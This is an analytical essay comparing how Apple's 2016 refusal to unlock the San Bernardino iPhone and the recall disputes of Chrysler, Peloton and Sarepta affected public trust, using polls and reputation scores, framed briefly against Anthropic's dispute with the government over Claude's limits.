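Facebook lost the public's trust without openly defying the government over safety. The few companies that have defied it are a more direct test of how a refusal affects trust. In 2016 Apple refused to weaken a protection on its phones, much as Anthropic refused to loosen Claude's limits ten years later. Chrysler in 2013, Peloton in 2021 and Sarepta in 2025 refused to recall a product or stop supplying it, as officials accused Anthropic of doing in the Fable 5 dispute. All three gave way within three weeks, while Apple held out until the government dropped its demand.

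### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015, a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone used by one of the killers, Syed Farook, but agents could not safely guess its passcode because the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and could have erased its data after ten. On 16 February 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to help. The FBI wanted the company to write a version of the iPhone's software without those protections, so that a computer could try thousands of passcodes.

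Apple refused the same day and explained why in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). It had already given the FBI the data it held and its engineers' advice, but it considered the software the FBI wanted "too dangerous to create". Apple argued that the software could unlock any iPhone in someone's physical possession, and that a government able to demand it could go on to demand surveillance tools. According to *Right to Privacy?* (2016), a brief from JUST Capital, which rates how justly companies behave, FBI director James Comey replied that agents wanted only a chance to guess one terrorist's passcode.

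No court settled the dispute. On 21 March the government reported that an outside company had shown the FBI another way into the phone. On 28 March, 41 days into Apple's refusal, it said the FBI had opened the phone and no longer needed Apple's help.

Two years later, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, showed that the FBI had been close to a solution when it went to court. One FBI unit head began asking outside companies for help only after a meeting on 11 February, although he knew that one of them was almost 90% of the way there. The inspector general found that the FBI's leaders had told Congress the truth when they said they had no method. But the same unit head recalled that the head of another unit was "definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could not continue. Apple was therefore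 right that the FBI could manage without the special software, though nobody tested its claim that the software would have endangered other customers.

### Seven polls on one refusal

Pollsters asked Americans about Apple's refusal at least seven times in about a month. The results ranged from an 11-point lead for Apple to a 40-point lead for the government.

Two of the polls took place over almost the same days but had opposite results. In Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), 51% of 1,002 adults said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. In Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016), a poll for Reuters, 46% agreed with Apple's decision to refuse and 35% disagreed. iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* attributes the difference to the wording. Pew first asked how much people had heard about the order, mentioning "terrorist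 attacks", and then gave one argument from each side. Ipsos told people about Apple's fear of hackers and future demands but gave no argument for the FBI.

That explanation is plausible for those two polls, but it does not fit the result of Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016). Rasmussen also gave only Apple's argument, that the privacy of all its customers might be at stake, yet 50% of likely voters disagreed with the company. Its question described the phone's owner as one of the terrorists who had committed a "massacre", whereas Ipsos wrote "one of the shooters". Rasmussen also polled likely voters by telephone, while Ipsos polled adults online.

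Support for Apple was lowest in YouGov's poll, which asked whether the company should obey the court order. Many people who worry about privacy would still say a company should obey a court. When YouGov asked about the general principle, 41% said protecting data was more important and 43% said cooperating with investigations was.

Two March polls found a closer split. *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America* (Chew, 2016) covered a Wall Street Journal/NBC News poll, and the blogger Gruber (2016) quoted a CBS News/*New York Times* poll.

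| Poll, 2016 | What people had to judge | With Apple | Against Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Reuters | Apple's decision to oppose the order | 46% | 35% |
| JUST Capital | Apple's decision not to comply | 45% | 37% |
| Wall Street Journal/NBC News | Whether Apple should cooperate | 47% | 42% |
| CBS News/New York Times | Whether Apple should unlock the phone | 45% | 50% |
| Pew Research Center | Whether Apple should unlock the phone | 38% | 51% |
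| Rasmussen Reports | Apple's decision not to meet the FBI's request | 36% | 50% |
| YouGov | Whether Apple should obey the order | 23% | 63% |

Gruber thought the gap had closed since Pew's poll. The government's lead did shrink from 13 points to 5, but chance alone can produce an 8-point difference in the lead between two polls of about 1,000 people, and the questions were not identical.

These polls measured whether people agreed with Apple, which is a poor guide to whether they trusted it. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) found that even iPhone owners leaned against the company, by 47% to 43%, yet they presumably trusted it enough to carry its phone. Opinions of Apple also shaped opinions of the refusal. JUST Capital found that some opponents doubted Apple's motives, and one thought it was acting mainly for publicity. They had some reason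 to be sceptical. Privacy is part of what Apple sells, so its refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity than giving up a large contract would be.

### Apple's reputation over the following year

Apple's refusal had no detectable effect on its image in the first weeks. YouGov's "Buzz" score for a brand is the share of people who have heard something positive about it in the past two weeks minus the share who have heard something negative. Apple's score did not change significantly among adults in general, Republicans, Democrats or Apple customers. Donald Trump, then running for president, had called for a boycott of Apple three days after the order. The headline of a poll story by Kokalitcheva (2016), *Apple's Fight With the FBI Isn't Keeping People From Wanting an iPhone*, is consistent with this.

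Harris's reputation score for Apple fell from 83.03 in the 2016 ranking to 82.07 in the 2017 one, according to AppleInsider (2017). Harris probably collected the first score before the court order, and it collected the second from 29 November to 16 December 2016. Apple fell from second place to fifth, but only about 300 people rated each company, so the drop in its score could be due to chance. Samsung's score fell by more than five points over the same period, after batteries in its Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire.

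A worldwide survey by the Reputation Institute recorded a slightly larger loss. Reisinger (2017), in *Apple Ranked Behind Google on This Corporate Reputation Study*, reported that Apple had lost 1.7 points in a year and dropped from 10th to 20th. The institute attributed Apple's weakness to its "citizenship" rating, which covers whether a company is a good influence on society. Admiration for Apple's stand on privacy in the FBI dispute should have raised that rating. However, the European Commission had ruled in August 2016 that Apple owed Ireland up to €13 billion in unpaid tax, and that ruling could easily have affected the rating more than the dispute did, especially outside the United States.

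By 2018 Apple had fallen to 29th in the Harris ranking. Google fell almost as far, from 8th to 28th, and Fortune (2018) linked both drops to a year of bad press about technology companies. Apple had also admitted in December 2017, during the Harris survey, that it slowed down older iPhones. Apple's refusal of the government's demand did not protect it from later criticism.

Refusing may have done little for Apple's reputation. A company that already scores 83 out of 100 has few doubters to win over, and most Americans had formed their opinion of Apple over years of using its products. A refusal should have more effect on the reputation of a company that people barely know.

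### Chrysler and the Jeep fuel tanks

On 3 June 2013, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked Chrysler to recall about 2.7 million older Jeeps. Their fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture them and start a fire. The agency linked the design to 51 deaths and calculated that the Jeeps' fatal crash rates were about double those of similar vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Chrysler’s Recall Refusal of 2.7M Jeeps Could Invite Major Liability* (2013).

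Chrysler refused the next day, saying the Jeeps were safe. It argued that such fires were about as common in comparable vehicles, and that the agency was applying a standard that had not existed when Chrysler built them. NHTSA agreed that the Jeeps had met the rules of their time but said those rules were only minimums. Much of the dispute was about which cars to compare the Jeeps with, so an ordinary driver could not easily tell who was right.

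The public heard almost entirely bad news about Jeep. YouGov (2013) found that Jeep's Buzz score fell from 10 to −6, its lowest in four years, within a week of the refusal, and the Chrysler brand's score fell from 7 to 1. YouGov asked the same question about Apple, so the companies' scores can be compared. Apple's score did not move, although Pew found that three-quarters of Americans had heard of its dispute. The good and bad things people heard about Apple must therefore have roughly balanced.

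On 18 June, two weeks after refusing, Chrysler settled. A former head of the agency told MPR News' *Chrysler agrees to recall of Jeeps* (2013) that the company probably saw little chance of winning, because courts give regulators wide latitude. The settlement was a compromise, although the Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler backs down, recalls 2.7 million Jeeps for fire risk* made it sound like a surrender. In its letter to the agency, Chrysler Group (2013) still denied any defect and declined to act on high-speed crashes, the main concern. It agreed to fit trailer hitches to an estimated 1.56 million Jeeps still on the road, as protection in low-speed impacts. Owners of Grand Cherokees from 1999 to 2004 got only an inspection of hitches made by other companies.

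Clarence Ditlow, the safety campaigner whose complaint started the investigation, objected that political appointees rather than engineers had made the deal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep recall*, he said that a hitch had failed to protect a four-year-old girl who died in a fire after another car hit her family's Jeep from behind.

Chrysler Group's US sales were 8% higher in June 2013 than a year earlier, and its sales of Jeep Grand Cherokees were 33% higher. Chrysler had moved the fuel tank in 2005, so the new Grand Cherokees did not share the old design. A buyer could believe the regulator and still buy one. Like Toyota's resale prices, these sales are better evidence about the product than about whether people believed the company.

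YouGov reported that the share of people who would consider buying a Jeep rose from 10% to 12% in autumn 2013 and stayed there until at least July 2015. YouGov suggested that relief after the recall might explain the rise, but the launch of a new Jeep Cherokee that autumn is at least as likely a cause.

Later events did not favour Chrysler. The regulator had counted 75 deaths by the time it closed its investigation, according to *CAS Statement on NHTSA $105 Million Fine of Fiat Chrysler*, from Ditlow's group, the Center for Auto Safety. In 2015 the company, by then called Fiat Chrysler, accepted a $105 million fine for mishandling 23 recalls. It also had to offer the owners of more than a million fire-prone Jeeps either a trade-in above market value or an incentive to get them repaired.

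### Peloton and the treadmill

On 17 April 2021, the Consumer Product Safety Commission urged people with children at home to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill because children, pets and objects could get pulled under its rear roller. The commission knew of 39 incidents, including the death of a child, and Good Morning America reported that 23 of them involved children. The commission released a video of a child trapped under a treadmill.

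Peloton had resisted recalling its treadmill, and it called the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) warning "inaccurate and misleading". Peloton (2021) said the treadmill was safe if owners followed the instructions to keep children, pets and objects away. But the CPSC found that children had also been hurt while an adult was using the machine (Fortune, 2021), which undercut this defence. By law, the CPSC had to publish the company's comments with its warning, so readers had to choose between the two accounts.

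Peloton gave way on 5 May, after 18 days, and recalled the Tread+. By then the commission knew of more than 70 incidents, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmill After Child’s Death and Over 70 Incidents* (2021). John Foley, Peloton's chief executive, apologised and said the company had made a mistake in its first response.

Peloton's shares fell about 7% on the first trading day after the warning and almost 15% on the day of the recall. Investors therefore reacted more to the recall than to the refusal, probably because Peloton had to stop selling the machine and offer refunds. The company expected to lose $165 million in revenue that quarter. The share price is a poor measure of the long-term damage because it was also falling as gyms reopened after the pandemic.

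The worst news for Peloton's credibility came in January 2023, when it agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, partly for not reporting the danger promptly. The commission said that Peloton had received more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being caught under the treadmill before it told the agency. The 2021 dispute had seemed to be about how to use a treadmill, but it then looked more like an integrity failure, as happened with Merck after Vioxx.

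### Sarepta and the gene therapy

Sarepta's drug Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that occurs almost always in boys. By July 2025, two young patients who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. A man in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same virus to deliver its gene, had also died. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys.

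Sarepta had already stopped supplying patients who could not walk. It refused to stop supplying those who could, saying it had seen no new danger to them. On 21 July, three days after refusing, it agreed to a pause, explaining that it needed a good working relationship with the FDA.

Sarepta's shares fell 36% on 18 July as investors learned of the third death and of the FDA's plans. The company had not yet refused the request, so the drop was not a response to the refusal.

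The FDA recommended on 28 July that shipments resume for patients who could walk, after finding that a boy's death in Brazil was unrelated to the drug. In November it restricted Elevidys to those patients and added its most serious type of warning. Both decisions supported Sarepta's distinction between patients who could walk and those who couldn't, but the company had given in to the FDA before the agency made either one.

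### Comparing the four refusals

| Company | What the government wanted | How the refusal ended | Effect on the company | What later came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2016 | Software to get past the iPhone's passcode protections | Government withdrew after 41 days | No clear change in its image | The FBI could open the phone without Apple |
| Chrysler, 2013 | Recall of 2.7 million Jeeps | Partial recall after 14 days | Jeep's Buzz score down 16 points in a week; sales up | Count of deaths rose from 51 to 75 |
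| Peloton, 2021 | Recall of the Tread+ | Full recall after 18 days | Shares down 7% after the warning, then 15% on recall | Company had known of many more incidents |
| Sarepta, 2025 | Halt to all Elevidys shipments | Pause after 3 days | Shares down 36% before it refused | FDA let shipments resume for some patients |

Four cases are very weak evidence that companies hold out when defending a protection and give in when defending a product. Apple was the only one of the four defending a protection and the only one that held out. But if three of the four were going to give in for reasons unrelated to the kind of demand, there would still be a one-in-four chance that Apple would be the exception.

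A fifth case also breaks the pattern. In 1996 Chrysler refused to recall 91,000 cars over an alleged seat-belt defect. The regulator sued and won, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1998 because the regulator had held Chrysler to a new standard, according to Insurance Journal.

Legal risk explains at least as well as public opinion how long the companies held out. Every day a company keeps a suspect product in use, someone may get hurt, and a jury may later hear that the company ignored a warning. Apple did not face that danger, because its refusal made its customers no less safe. Sarepta also needed the FDA's approval for its other drugs. A quick reversal is therefore weak evidence that customers had turned against the company.

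A visible victim seems to hurt a company's image mainly when the company's own product did the harm. The San Bernardino murders were as visible as the harm in any case here, and they probably explain why most people told Pew that Apple should unlock the phone. But people did not blame Apple for the murders, and its image did not change. Peloton, by contrast, had to explain a video of its own treadmill trapping a child. Sarepta's case was different because many families of boys with Duchenne wanted its drug to stay available despite the deaths, weighing its risks against a disease that would otherwise kill their sons.

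Distrust of a particular agency on a particular subject is more relevant to the differences than general trust in government, which hardly varied and so cannot explain them. In long-running polls, only about a fifth of Americans trusted the federal government to do the right thing most of the time in 2013, 2016, 2021 and 2025. Ipsos found that 55% of Americans expected the government to use the ability to unlock phones to spy on iPhone users. A similar share is unlikely to suspect a car-safety agency of wanting to harm drivers. The fear of spying helped Apple less than it might have, because people feared terrorism too. *Apple vs. FBI* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2016) reports that in December 2015, 56% worried more that anti-terrorism policy did too little to protect the country, and 28% worried more that it went too far in restricting civil liberties.

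Party loyalty mattered much less in 2016 than in the Pentagon dispute. YouGov found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats wanted Apple to obey the order. The gap was small, and Republicans supported the order more even though the president was a Democrat. Trump's call for a boycott did not make Apple a partisan brand, perhaps because he was still one candidate among several and the White House was not attacking the company's politics.

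New facts emerged too late to affect any of the refusals. The inspector general published his account of the iPhone dispute two years later, and Peloton was penalized almost two years after its recall. New evidence helped only Sarepta within days, and by then the company had already backed down. Proof that a company was right or wrong can therefore change its standing among regulators, investors and people who follow the subject, but most of the public will have stopped paying attention.

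### The refusals nobody remembers

Famous refusals are a misleading sample of all refusals. Chrysler carried out 52 recalls in the three years before the Jeep dispute, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NHTSA asks for Liberty, Grand Cherokee recall. Jeep says 'no.'* noted that the company's refusal was rare enough to make front pages. Unusual news gets more attention, so the fall in Jeep's Buzz score was probably larger than an ordinary disagreement with a regulator would cause.

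Successful refusals are also harder to find. When a company privately persuades a regulator to drop a request, the news doesn't report it and nobody counts it as a refusal. Apple was fighting the government over locked devices in at least ten other cases in early 2016, according to Kokalitcheva, but the polls were about San Bernardino. That case had the least sympathetic phone owner, which gave the FBI good reason to choose it for a public fight. Apple might have won more support in a case about a suspected drug dealer's phone, or the public might never have noticed the case.

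A fair test would track the reputation of every company on a regulator's full list of requests, including those that disputed a request quietly. The list would include Chrysler's seat-belt case, which lasted two years and ended in a clear win for the company. People cite the two-week Jeep dispute instead.
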